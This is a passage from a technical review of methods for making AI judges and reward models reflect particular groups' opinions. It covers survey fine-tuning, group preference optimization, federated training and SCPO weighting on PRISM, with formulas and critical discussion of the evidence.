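A community judge will have to judge subjects that no pollster has asked the community about. For Llama-2-7B, the distance fell on all 14 polls in OpinionQA, but by very different amounts. On trust in science it fell from 0.159 to 0.053, and on guns only from 0.191 to 0.145. No training poll had guns as its main topic, while several dealt with the pandemic and one with scientists, so related questions in the training data probably help, but they don't explain all of the variation. One training poll covered modern family life, yet the distance on a poll about American families, which fell from 0.209 to 0.139, was still the second-largest of the 14 after training.

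Changing the pollster did less harm, as the models closed 47% to 51% of the gap on the General Social Survey, at least as much as on Pew's own questions. This is encouraging because the two organisations recruit and weight their respondents differently. However, both ask the US public multiple-choice questions, so the change is smaller than it may sound.

Suh and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B on 23 groups absent from the training records. It closed 43% of the gap on average, nearly as much as for the groups it had trained on. The training data had no age groups, yet the model closed 55% of the gap for people aged 18 to 29 and 44% for those over 65. It did worst on people whose race Pew records as "other" (28%) and on Orthodox Christians (30%). Suh and colleagues suspect that "other" covers people too different from each other for the model to infer their views from those of white, Black,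 Asian and Hispanic respondents.

However, the people in these new groups also belonged to groups in the training data. A 70-year-old Republican in Texas, for example, had already contributed to the figures for Republicans and for the South. The "very conservative" group, for which the model closed 56% of the gap, is also similar to the "conservative" group in the training data. The result supports using the method for a new subgroup of the American public, but it is much weaker evidence for a community that pollsters don't identify, such as the members of a forum.

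### Whole countries

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used almost the same method for national populations. They trained seven models on 150 World Values Survey questions from 46 countries. For testing, they held back about 60 other questions, a set of African countries and a set of medium-GDP countries. They scored predictions by 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so higher is better. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score rose from 0.613 to 0.823, and all the other models improved too.

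Llama-3-8B-Instruct did worse on new questions than on new countries. It scored 0.88 to 0.89 when predicting how new countries would answer the training questions. On new questions it scored about 0.78, whether or not the country was in the training data. The model seems to have learned mainly how people tend to answer particular questions.

A control test supports this reading. When Cao and colleagues replaced the country in the prompt with another chosen at random, the trained model's average fell only from 0.823 to 0.786, which preserved 82% of its improvement. Across the seven models, this share ranged from 47% to 90%. Countries give similar answers to many questions, and on those even a judge that knew their differences perfectly would lose little from the swap. But Cao and colleagues also found that the models' predictions varied less from country to country than the real answers did.

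The improvement carried over to questions from Pew's international polls, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score rose from 0.617 to 0.767 for ten of the training countries and by a similar amount for the medium-GDP set. Part of what the model learned depended on the order of the answer options, since shuffling them lowered its score for African countries on the training questions from 0.881 to 0.820. Cao and colleagues conclude that even the best models make systematic errors and caution against using them to simulate surveys.

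### Opinions inferred from advertising

Surveys are expensive, so some researchers have looked for signs of opinion in behavior. In *ALPHA*, Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.5 million ads from Meta's public library, which lists how many people of each age, gender and US state saw each ad. If a group saw an ad more than others did, after adjusting for each group's size in the census, they took this as a sign of interest. From these data they made ALPHA50M, a set of 50 million training examples with no opinion labels. In some examples, the model predicts which age group an ad appeals to most, and in others it rewrites an ad to suit a different state.

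The idea has some support. People in states and regions with similar advertising patterns also tended to give similar answers in Pew surveys, with a correlation of 0.87. For groups defined by age and gender, the correlation was 0.65.

Training on the ads brought small gains. On OpinionQA, Llama-2-7B-chat's score for answering as a named group rose from 79.2 to 82.0, and the 70B version's rose from 82.3 to 83.3. If these are Santurkar and colleagues' alignment scores multiplied by 100, then 82.0 means a distance of 0.18, about the same as a uniform guess in Suh and colleagues' test. On the same scale, Suh and colleagues' survey-trained Llama-2-7B would score 89.4. The two studies may have used different questions, but such a large difference suggests that surveys are a far stronger source of opinions than ad delivery.

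One reason may be that the ad data reflects targeting as well as opinion, even after adjusting for population size. If a company aims an ad at young women, they will see it whatever they think of it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also trained on chatbot conversations and other behavioural data, so the ads may not account for all of the gain.

Randomised tests avoid the targeting problem because chance decides who sees what. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) used them to test an 8-billion-parameter model trained on records of which headlines people clicked. The model picked the more successful of two new headlines more often than any of the prompted, untuned models did. Comparing two pieces of text is closer to a judge's work than answering a poll is. But people also click on headlines they dislike, so a judge trained on clicks would learn what attracts an audience,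 which may not be what the audience approves of.

### From answer options to free text

Judging chatbot replies is a different task from predicting poll answers, because a reply has no list of options. It may contain several opinions or none, and it varies in clarity, politeness and accuracy. Survey records don't show which of these qualities a group cares about. Cao and colleagues accordingly say that their trained models are suitable only for predicting survey answers.

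In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) re-examined the approach of *CultureLLM* and tested whether survey training changes how a model judges real text. They trained a separate LoRA module on World Values Survey data for each of ten cultures, such as Korean, Turkish and Arabic, and had the models label texts as offensive or not. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 23.8 to 27.2 out of 100 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 30.0 to 28.0 for the instruction-tuned version.

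Even the base model's gain may have little to do with culture. Its share of unusable answers fell from 20% to 15% after training, so it may simply have become better at following instructions. A culture's own module also wasn't always the best one for that culture's texts. In the instruction-tuned Llama, it scored on average only 76% as high as the best of the ten modules. Adding written examples of social norms to the survey data raised this figure to 89% in Llama, but by only two percentage points in Gemma and Qwen.

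*Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023) reports that after training on global moral surveys, GPT-2 could predict moral ratings for new countries and topics, but did worse than before on a separate set of moral norms.

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, found more transfer, though they trained on artificial answers instead of a real group's. They had three models rate 594 statements about values such as security, achievement and conformity on a scale from 1 to 6. They then trained a copy of each model to give the lowest rating to every statement about one value and keep its other ratings the same. The models then judged posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o had labeled each post with the verdict that someone who cared less about the value would give.

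The training worked well on new survey statements, lowering ratings of the chosen value by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average. The effect on the Reddit verdicts was weaker, equivalent to moving about 2.5, 5 and 9 percentage points of probability from one verdict to the opposite one for the three models. For conformity, all three models moved slightly in the wrong direction.

The wording of the statements mattered. Most of the conformity statements were about restraint and following rules. When Nie and colleagues rewrote them to describe actions, all three models moved in the right direction. Rewriting statements about three other values to describe restraint instead of action weakened their effect in every model. Judges trained on two questionnaires that measure the same value may therefore give different verdicts. The models in this test chose from three fixed verdicts, and Nie and colleagues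 leave open-ended text to future work.

Two tests from 2026 involve open-ended text, but they evaluate the models that write it. *VISTA* (2026) uses a person's answers to 18 survey questions to steer a model's writing, and a second model identifies which side the text takes. Grief-Albert and colleagues had models write interview answers as members of a group, and a second model sorted the answers into the poll's options. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B was better than the base version at stating a group's percentages, with an undivided distance of 0.422 against 0.492 (lower is better). When the two versions wrote answers, the order reversed, with 0.703 for the instruction-tuned version and 0.457 for the base version. All three instruction-tuned models in the test also wrote answers that roughly doubled the real differences between groups. So a model that can say what a group thinks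 may still exaggerate how its members differ from other groups when it writes as them, and success at one task is poor evidence about the other.

A direct test would be to train a judge on a group's survey answers and then compare its scores for chatbot replies with the group's own ratings of those replies. None of these studies did this. PRISM would allow a small version of the test, because its participants both answered a survey and scored replies.

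## How does group preference optimization adapt to a new group from a few answers?

Suh and colleagues' models learned from about 70,000 survey records. Few communities could supply nearly that many, and a congregation or forum might answer only fifteen questions. Training a judge on so little data usually fails, because a large model can memorise fifteen answers without learning anything that helps it predict a sixteenth. Group preference optimization (GPO), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this with meta-training, which means training a model on many other groups so that it learns how to adapt to a new one from a few examples. The model learns which opinions tend to go together and uses those patterns to predict the new group's other answers. For example, a group's answers on religion and immigration help predict its answer on same-sex marriage.

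### How GPO works

GPO uses two models. A large language model with frozen weights turns text into numbers, and a much smaller transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) is trained to make the predictions.

GPO first joins a question to one of its answer options and runs the text through the large model. The model produces a list of numbers for every word or word fragment, and GPO averages these lists into one, called an embedding, which represents the whole text. Keeping only the last fragment's list instead lowers the alignment score on OpinionQA from 0.946 to 0.903. GPO then pairs each embedding, x, with the share of the group that chose that option, y. A question with four options gives four pairs, and a group's full dataset is a list of pairs from (x_1, y_1) to (x_n, y_n). Each pair takes one position in the small transformer's input, however long the question is,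 which leaves room for many examples.

In each round of meta-training, the program picks one training group at random. It splits that group's questions into context, for which the small transformer sees the shares, and targets, for which it has to predict them. All the options of a question go to the same side, so the transformer can't work out a missing share by subtraction. The program then adjusts the transformer's weights to increase this quantity:

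L(θ) = E_{g,m} [ sum over i from m+1 to n of log p_θ(y_i | x_1…x_n, y_1…y_m) ]

θ is the small transformer's weights, g is the chosen group and m is the number of context examples. The sum is over the log-probabilities that the transformer gives to the targets' real shares, and E is the average over groups and values of m. In the experiments m ranged from 10 to 100, so the transformer was trained on both short and long lists. Adding separate terms treats the targets as independent given the context. Zhao and colleagues also tried versions that modelled the links between targets, but saw no noticeable improvement.

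A transformer combines information from different positions through attention, and a mask determines which positions each position can use. In GPO, each context pair can use the others, while each target can use the context but not the other targets. The prediction for one target question therefore doesn't depend on which other target questions are in the same batch.

Ordinary transformers also add a positional encoding, a signal that marks where each item stands in the sequence. Language needs this, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words. A group's survey answers have no natural order, so GPO leaves the signal out, and shuffling the context can't change the prediction. Without positions, the transformer couldn't match each share to its embedding, so GPO combines each x and y into a single input, with a zero in place of y for the targets. These choices helped GPO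 score 0.798 to 0.820 with Alpaca-7B embeddings, apparently on the country data, while a standard transformer with positional encodings and the usual left-to-right mask scored 0.772 to 0.782.

### A new group with three known answers

Suppose a religious association has polled its members on three yes-or-no questions. Eighty percent said religion is very important in their lives, thirty-five percent said the country should admit more immigrants, and forty-five percent said climate change is a serious threat. The association never asked members whether legal same-sex marriage is good or bad for society, and a developer wants to predict how they would answer.

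The large model turns the three known questions into six embeddings, one for each answer option, and GPO attaches the shares 0.80, 0.20, 0.35, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.55. The unanswered question adds two more embeddings, for "good" and "bad", each with a zero in place of a share. All eight go into the small transformer together. The positions for "good" and "bad" can each draw on the six known pairs but not on each other.

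Suppose the transformer outputs −0.3 for "good" and 0.5 for "bad". A final step, the softmax, turns these scores into shares that sum to one:

share of "good" = e^−0.3 / (e^−0.3 + e^0.5) = 0.31

The transformer predicts 31% "good" and 69% "bad" without any change to its weights. If the association later polls its members on a fourth subject, the developer adds two more pairs to the input and runs the transformer again. The transformer receives the group's answers but no description of who the group is.

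### What the experiments found

Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on the 22 US groups in OpinionQA and on 14 countries in GlobalOpinionQA. They used embeddings from Alpaca-7B and Llama-2-13B-chat, both 2023 models that are now obsolete. They meta-trained GPO on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the rest. For each new group, they gave GPO 15 context samples with Alpaca or 20 with Llama.

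Averaged over both models and all three splits, GPO scored 7.1% higher than the next best method on the US groups and 8.4% higher on the countries. The improvement is larger when measured as a reduction in the gap to a perfect score of 1. With Alpaca, GPO scored 0.920, 0.926 and 0.946 on the US groups as the share of groups in meta-training rose, averaging about 0.93. If the 7.1% lead also holds for Alpaca alone, the next best method scored about 0.87, so GPO nearly halved the gap, from 0.13 to 0.07.

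The second-best method on the US groups also used meta-training. It fine-tuned the large model itself to predict a group's next answer from sample answers in the prompt. On the country data, this took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO, and the model's maximum prompt length limited the number of samples.

Methods that learned from one group alone did worse than group preference optimization. One of them, the obvious way to build a community judge, was to train a reward model on the group's 15 or 20 samples. It did worse than fine-tuning the model to answer as the group had, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to so few examples. Putting the samples in the prompt of an untuned model did even worse on OpinionQA, where it scored below the same model with no information about the group.

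GPO's scores fell from 0.920, 0.926 and 0.946 to 0.900, 0.916 and 0.926 when the researchers attached an embedding of the group's description to every pair. They think the small transformer has too little world knowledge to interpret an unfamiliar group's description. Not needing a description is an advantage for a community with no recognised name, such as a forum, whose members can be described by their answers alone.

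GPO can also treat a single person as a group. Zhao and colleagues took 100 respondents from each of 15 polls and used 12 of each person's 30 answers to predict the other 18. After meta-training on 40% of the people, GPO predicted the remaining people's choices more accurately across the 15 polls than the methods it was compared with.

### How few is "few"?

For a group, each of the 15 samples is a complete poll result. The paper's appendix shows the prompt that the rival prompting method received, and each sample in it is a question with the group's full response distribution, such as 25% for A, 35% for B and 40% for C. If 100 members answer each question, 15 samples require 1,500 answers. A community could poll five members instead, but the typical error in each share would then be about 22 percentage points on an evenly split question. A sample is one answer from one person only in the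 test on individuals.

The method also needs far more data from other groups than from the new one. Forty percent of the 22 US groups is about nine groups, and with 500 questions each, GPO trains on about 4,500 response distributions before the new group supplies any. At 80%, it trains on about 9,000. Such data are easy to get for a group that resembles the ones pollsters already study, but a forum would first have to find several other forums that had answered a common set of questions.

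The results also depend on which questions the small transformer had already seen. Zhao and colleagues kept the test groups out of meta-training, but they don't describe holding out any questions, and all the groups answered the same ones. So when the transformer was tested on Hindus' views on climate change, it had most likely trained on other groups' answers to the same question. This makes the task easier, because it amounts to filling a gap in a table column that is mostly known. Cao and colleagues' tuned Llama-3 had the same advantage and did better on new countries than on new questions.

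It would also explain why GPO seems so much better than the models in Suh and colleagues' test. GPO's score of 0.946 on the US groups corresponds to a distance of 0.054, against 0.094 for the tuned Llama-3-70B, which had not been trained on those questions. GPO also had 15 real answers from each group, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiar questions, but a small transformer on top of Alpaca seems unlikely to predict public opinion better otherwise. The same advantage makes the failure of the single-group reward model less informative. That model had 15 or 20 poll results to learn from, while GPO had thousands, probably including results for the test questions.

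Zhao and colleagues compared GPO with a uniform guess and six ways of prompting or training a language model, but not with a simpler baseline. If other groups have already answered a question, the simplest prediction for a new group is their average answer. Suppose the training groups split 45/30/20/5 on average and the new group splits 50/30/15/5. The Wasserstein distance between the two is 0.10, or 0.033 after rescaling, so the average would get an alignment score of 0.967 without using any answers from the new group.

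The average would be a much worse prediction for some groups than for others. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* reports that Jordan, Libya and Egypt answer very similarly, while Bangladesh, China and Myanmar resemble few other countries. The US test also used questions chosen because groups disagree on them, which should make the average less accurate. GPO does more than repeat the average, because its predictions change with the context. Given Hindus' answers to 15 other questions, it correctly raised its prediction of the share choosing the first option on a climate question. But without the average as a baseline, it's impossible to tell how much of the 0.946 comes from adapting to the group.

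Recent work on survey prediction has made the test stricter, both in how it holds out questions and in the simple baselines it uses. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* keeps one whole Pew poll out of training, so its questions are new to the model. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) splits country surveys by question text, with 70% for training, 10% for development and 20% for testing. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares language models that imitate individual respondents with two baselines, the most common answer to each question and a table of answers by demographic group, both calculated from a separate half of the respondents. None of the three papers evaluates GPO itself.

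### Training without pooling the data

GPO's meta-training needs every group's data in one place, which communities may refuse if the data are private ratings rather than published polls. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained the same small transformer by federated learning. Each group trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the new weights to a central server. The server averages them, giving more influence to groups with more data, and sends the result back for another round.

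The federated version of GPO used the same country data as ordinary GPO, with 60% of the countries for training and 40% for testing, and Alpaca-7B for the embeddings. It scored about 4% higher than ordinary GPO on new countries, and its scores were about as even across countries as ordinary GPO's.

They also report that it learned 46% faster, because it came close to its final loss after 634 rounds, while ordinary GPO needed 1,180 passes through the groups. But each federated round includes six passes over every group's data, so 634 rounds make 3,804 passes, more than three times as many. The method therefore needed fewer rounds of communication but more training, and the extra training may account for some or all of the 4% gain. Keeping the data local does not guarantee privacy, since, as Srewa and colleagues note, an attacker may be able to infer sensitive information from the weights that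 groups share.

### Can GPO's predictions train a chatbot?

A separate module also has to fit into the rest of a developer's training process. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot on a reward model's scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on preference pairs. Oh and colleagues object that GPO wasn't designed for either method and isn't straightforward to add. In their test on four countries in GlobalOpinionQA, GPO scored 83.3, barely above an untuned reward model's 83.0, while their own fine-tuned reward models scored 89.7. However, the choice of countries favoured their method.

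Zhao and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Their appendix explains that GPO could learn from ratings or pairwise choices instead of survey shares, and that its output could then serve as the reward in RLHF. A developer could also have a chatbot write several replies and keep the one that GPO scores highest, but the researchers tested neither idea.

Two later studies did put the small transformer into a training loop. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) used it as each country's reward model while training Gemma-2B-it, a small Google chatbot. The chatbot reads a survey question and states what percentage of people would choose each option. Each country's reward model estimates these percentages itself and rewards the chatbot for coming close to its estimate. The server combines the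 countries' rewards into one, and proximal policy optimization, a standard RLHF algorithm, uses it to update the chatbot.

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), by the same team, extended this to three other small models and to the US groups. It gives more weight to groups that the chatbot has served badly so far. If one country's running score is 0.7 and another's is 0.8, the first country's weight is about 2.7 times as high. This weighting raised the score of the worst-served group by up to 28% compared with a plain average of the rewards.

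These studies show that GPO's predictions can be used in standard training, but not that the trained chatbot matches real people any better. *APPA* scores the chatbot against the predictors' estimates, which Srewa and colleagues treat as a stand-in for the survey results, so a chatbot that copied a predictor's mistakes would get a perfect score. The chatbot also gives one set of percentages per question as a compromise between all the groups, whereas GPO was meant to give each group its own prediction. And it still answers multiple-choice questions, so the harder step of scoring free text for a group remains untested.

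### From survey shares to preference pairs

*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) applies meta-training directly to preference pairs, which are closer to a judge's work. It keeps GPO's division into context and targets, but each example is a pair of replies and the user's choice between them. One network condenses each context pair into a list of numbers and averages the lists. A second network uses the average to score a new reply, so the same reply can score high for one user and low for another.

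The first experiment used artificial data, with two kinds of users who agree about half the options and disagree about the rest. With no examples, the model predicted 75% of choices correctly, the same as an ordinary reward model. One example raised this to 80%, five to 94% and ten to 97%. This task is easy because the model only has to work out from the examples which of two types a user belongs to. The second experiment used real chatbot replies, but the users were again simulated, and chose either the more helpful reply or the more honest one.

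Kobalczyk and colleagues also built a version for DPO, in which the user's examples adjust the chatbot's weights while it is running. This addresses the other half of the objection to GPO, although this version too has been tested on only two kinds of simulated user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses meta-training to find starting weights from which a reward model can adapt to a new user with very little feedback.

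The reward model in Hong, Tang and Wang's *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) has no separate module. It is itself a language model, and it reads the example pairs in its prompt before scoring replies. It gives each reply a score and a measure of confidence. From these it produces a Beta distribution over the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B, rather than a single probability. The mean follows the standard rule for preference pairs, so a 2-point lead still means 88%. The confidence measures combine into a total, τ, and a higher τ makes the distribution narrower. Around a mean of 88%, the typical spread is about 9 percentage points when τ is 12 and about 3 when τ is 120.

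Training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the reply people preferred, but penalises it for moving away from a flat distribution in which every probability is equally likely. The penalty shrinks as the number of examples grows, so the model learns to give less extreme probabilities when it has few examples. Under the settings used in the main tests, Hong and colleagues' formula for the best possible output gives a mean of 92% with one example and 99.4% with 16. An ordinary reward model has no such limit, so training keeps pushing its probabilities towards 100%.

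The model was trained on a general-purpose set of preference pairs, with up to 16 examples in the prompt, and tested with up to 64. On RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models pick the better reply, its accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model scored 70.2% with no examples, so the examples gave almost no advantage in general accuracy. They are useful for changing the standard the model judges by. When the examples consistently favoured the more harmful or dishonest reply, the model did the same in up to 89% of new pairs, which a fixed reward model can't do.

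The model can also partly reflect disagreement within a group. Hong and colleagues reversed anywhere from none to all of the example labels, and measured how often the model chose the reversed answer on new moral dilemmas. With 64 examples, the share of reversed answers differed from the share of reversed labels by 7.6 percentage points on average. So if 30% of a community's labels went against the majority, the model would choose the minority's answer on very roughly 30% of new pairs. This reproduces the overall rate of disagreement, but doesn't show that the model can identify which questions people disagree about.

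The model outputs ordinary scores, so it can be used in reinforcement learning without the adjustments that GPO needs. It provided the reward for training a small model in mathematics, using eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as examples. The small model then solved 53.8% of the problems in a standard test, compared with 51.4% when trained with an ordinary reward model and 50.4% when trained with a program that checked answers against the correct ones.

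Hong and colleagues didn't test the method on any real community's preferences, which are likely to be harder to infer. Reversing every label is a simple change that shows up in every example. But a congregation might disagree with a general-purpose judge only about replies that touch on faith, so a random sample of its preferences could contain very few examples of those disagreements.

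## What happens when a reward model is trained on one country's preference labels?

A developer with a few thousand preference pairs from one country can train on them directly, without first learning from other groups. The usual method takes a general-purpose reward model, trained on a broad pool of labels, and continues its training on the country's pairs. The most detailed test of this method covers seven countries in PRISM. The gains were modest and depended on which labels the model learned from and which replies the raters chose between.

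### The Bradley-Terry loss

Reward models learn from pairs by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, which builds on the standard rule for turning a gap in scores into a probability. For a prompt x, a preferred reply y₊ and a rejected reply y₋:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The σ term is the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.69 when the two replies have equal scores, 0.13 when the preferred reply scores 2 points higher, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower.

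Each training step raises the preferred reply's score relative to the rejected reply's, in proportion to 1 minus the probability the model assigned to that preference. This quantity is 0.12 when the preferred reply leads by 2 and 0.73 when it trails by 1, so the labels that contradict the model most also change it most. That is useful when a label reflects a real national preference, but a careless label that contradicts the model equally has the same effect.

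### How SCPO filters and weights pairs

Many of a country's preference labels reflect nothing specific to that country. In PRISM, an Israeli participant who asked how to mow a lawn scored clear instructions at 100 and a garbled reply at 12, as almost anyone would. Oh and colleagues designed steerable cultural preference optimization (SCPO) to focus training on the labels that a general model gets wrong, without letting the most extreme ones dominate.

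Both steps use a frozen general model, whose scores are written r_g. Filtering starts from the probability that this model gives to the reply the country's rater preferred:

p = σ(r_g(x, y₊) − r_g(x, y₋))

SCPO keeps a pair only if p is below a threshold, τ. With τ at 0.5, it keeps exactly the pairs on which the rater and the general model disagree. Weighting then multiplies each remaining pair's loss by W:

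W = min(e^((r_g(x, y₊) − r_g(x, y₋)) / β), 1)

weighted loss = −W × ln σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

Here r is the model being trained, which can start as a copy of the general model. The temperature β sets how sharply the weight falls as disagreement grows.

Suppose the general model scores the preferred reply 0.2 and the rejected one 1.2. The gap is −1, so p is 0.27 and the pair passes the filter. With β at 1, its weight is e^−1, or 0.37. A β of 0.25 would cut the weight to 0.02, and a β of 4 would raise it to 0.78.

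At the start of training, this pair pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.73 × 0.37 = 0.27, which equals p. When β is 1, the force equals p for every pair on which the rater and the general model disagree, because (1 − p) × p/(1 − p) = p. A near-tie therefore has a force of almost 0.5, and a pair with a p of 0.01 has almost none. SCPO thus gives less force to pairs with a lower p, whereas the ordinary loss gives them more and would give the pair with a p of 0.01 a force of 0.99.

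The paper confusingly calls a pair "divergent" when p is high and explains this as the general model strongly preferring the reply that the raters rejected. A high p actually means that the model strongly prefers the reply they chose. The equations lower the weight when p is low, and the paper's worked examples are consistent with this.

### Accuracy in seven countries

Oh and colleagues used the seven PRISM countries that had more than 20 participants, leaving out the United States and Britain as majority opinion. In each country they trained on 85% of the people and tested on the rest. The general model was OpenAssistant's reward model, a small and fairly old one. The table shows the percentage of held-back pairs that each version ranked correctly, with the variation over three training runs:

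| Country | Untuned | Ordinary tuning | SCPO, default settings | SCPO, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5 | 60.0 ± 0.1 | 61.1 ± 0.7 | 59.9 ± 0.7 |
| South Africa | 64.1 | 61.8 ± 0.3 | 60.4 ± 1.3 | 64.2 ± 0.4 |
| New Zealand | 56.5 | 62.6 ± 1.4 | 61.9 ± 0.6 | 62.3 ± 0.6 |
| Australia | 59.6 | 59.9 ± 0.8 | 59.2 ± 0.1 | 60.3 ± 0.6 |
| Mexico | 51.6 | 60.9 ± 1.5 | 67.7 ± 1.8 | 63.4 ± 1.3 |
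| Israel | 63.0 | 66.0 ± 1.1 | 64.3 ± 0.5 | 67.8 ± 0.5 |
| Canada | 60.4 | 63.6 ± 0.9 | 64.5 ± 0.4 | 66.1 ± 0.2 |
| Average | 58.6 | 62.1 | 62.7 | 63.4 |

Ordinary tuning on all of a country's pairs provided most of the improvement, 3.6 points on average. SCPO added 0.6 points with its default settings (τ = 0.5, β = 1) and 1.3 points with tuned settings (τ = 0.7, β = 1.1). The default version's lead over ordinary tuning came entirely from Mexico. Across the other six countries, it averaged 61.9%, compared with 62.3% for ordinary tuning.

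The tuned figure is probably slightly too high. The paper describes no separate validation set, and the chosen values of τ and β are the ones that scored best when Oh and colleagues tried a range of each on the test pairs. Also, at a threshold of 0.7, about 30% of the pairs the filter keeps are ones where the general model already favors the response the country prefers, so the best version of SCPO doesn't train only on disagreements.

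The error bars understate the uncertainty because they measure how much the result varies with the order of the training data, but not with the choice of people in the test set. Judging by the reported percentages, Mexico's test set has about 122 pairs and Chile's about 462. If the pairs were independent, an accuracy near 60% would have a standard error of 4.4 points in Mexico and 2.3 in Chile. The real errors are larger because each set contains many pairs from the same few people. For the seven-country average, the standard error is at least 1.1 points, so SCPO's 1.3-point lead over ordinary tuning could be due to chance.

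Even a perfect model of these raters would score well below 100%. Kirk and colleagues asked returning PRISM participants to both rate and rank four chatbots. The ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time, and the reported rank correlation implies that they put about 78% of pairs in the same order. Participants were judging whole conversations, so the figure for single replies may differ, but the results suggest that 63% is closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

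Filtering without weighting averaged 46.9% accuracy, which is worse than guessing and 15 points below ordinary tuning. With τ at 0.5, every training label is the opposite of the general model's prediction, so the easiest pattern to learn is to reverse those predictions. Weighting reduces this problem but also lowers accuracy on the pairs where a country's preferences are distinctive.

But the filter's choice of pairs does matter, at least for this model and with a threshold that suits it. Oh and colleagues also trained on random sets of pairs, each as large as the set that the filter keeps at τ = 0.7, using the same weights. Those models averaged 60.3%, compared with 63.7% for the filtered set.

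Tuning helped a stronger general model much less. Tülu 3, a reward model from 2024 with 8 billion parameters, averaged 62.6% before any tuning, already slightly above OpenAssistant's model after ordinary tuning. Training Tülu on each country's pairs raised its average only to 62.9%, and weighting alone raised it to 63.0%. Filtering with weighting lowered it to 61.4%, or 61.8% with tuned settings. Filtering alone lowered it to 39.1%, close to the 37.4% that Tülu would score if all its original verdicts were reversed. Oh and colleagues suspect that the larger model overfits when it has fewer pairs. It is also possible that much of what OpenAssistant's model learned from a country's labels was how to recognise a good answer, which Tülu could already do.

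The results on GlobalOpinionQA look much stronger, but they are harder to interpret. The reward model scored each answer option as if it were a reply to the survey question, and Oh and colleagues compared the scores with the share of the country's respondents who chose each option. SCPO raised the similarity score from 83.0 to 92.6 for Chile, from 84.0 to 92.5 for Mexico and from 82.9 to 91.9 for Canada, while Australia's fell from 82.1 to 81.8. The reported comparison omits the ordinarily tuned model, so we can't tell whether filtering and weighting caused the gains. The gains also may not reflect national opinion. If tuning only shrank the gaps between scores, the predicted shares would become more even, which could be enough to bring them closer to most polls. A group-swap test between Chile and Canada would have helped to settle this.

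### Are large disagreements culture or noise?

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as lapses of attention and unclear instructions, from signal, which comes from raters' beliefs and experience. SCPO depends on the argument by Oh and colleagues that a label is more likely to be noise the further it departs from the general model's view.

Down-weighting large disagreements assumes that the country mostly agrees with the general model, which is least true where a national judge would be most useful. Suppose 10% of labels are coin flips, and the rest come from people who share the general model's preferences. If the model gives a reply a probability of 27%, about 17% of the labels favouring that reply are noise. At 5%, the noise rises to 53%, so a low weight makes sense. But if 90% of the country's people prefer a reply that the general model gives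 5%, only 6% of the labels favouring it are noise, and SCPO still gives each of them a weight of about 0.05.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates raters who are more likely to mislabel a pair when the two replies are close in quality. They choose correctly 73% of the time when the gap is 1 point, but only 52% when it is 0.1. Oh and colleagues also note that close pairs are more likely to be mislabelled, yet their method gives these pairs more weight. When the label on a close pair goes against the general model, it might reflect a subtle cultural preference, as they suggest, or mostly chance.

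The general model can also be wrong. A Canadian participant asked how to start learning Japanese and whether they were too old. They preferred a reply that addressed the question to one that began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language", as if continuing the user's message. The general model scored the sensible reply at −1.5 and the odd one at 4.75. With β at 1, SCPO gives this pair a weight of 0.002, although the rater was plainly right and the choice wasn't specifically Canadian.

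PRISM records how strongly people preferred one reply to another, but SCPO doesn't use that information. The Canadian scored the two replies 31 and 11 out of 100. A Chilean who asked why they shouldn't cheat in their final exams scored two replies 94 and 93, which is barely a preference, and that pair has a weight of 0.5.

Some evidence also supports SCPO. Replies from the most extreme 5% of disagreements include one that breaks off into computer code and another that rambles about a drunken mother, so some of these labels are probably mistakes. When Oh and colleagues reversed the scheme to give large disagreements extra weight, the average accuracy of OpenAssistant's model fell to 56.6%. But this was a severe test, because a single extreme pair could then count hundreds of times as much as an ordinary one.

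Correct labels can also harm training. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, ranked preference pairs by how badly a model that hadn't trained on them predicted their labels. Chatbots trained by DPO did better without the hardest pairs. If those pairs were mainly mislabelled, reversing their labels should have helped, but reversing the hardest 40% didn't. Larger models could also use more of the hard pairs. The best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. Down-weighting hard pairs may therefore be sensible for a small model even when the labels are right, but the developer shouldn't conclude from a pair's difficulty that the raters were wrong.

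Many disagreements come from personal taste rather than culture or noise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair, and found substantial disagreement on 39% and 24% of pairs. More than 75% of the disagreements they sampled involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. Length played a part in 38% of cases in one dataset and 44% in the other. In PRISM, each prompt has only one rater, so there's no way to check whether other Canadians would have made the same choice.

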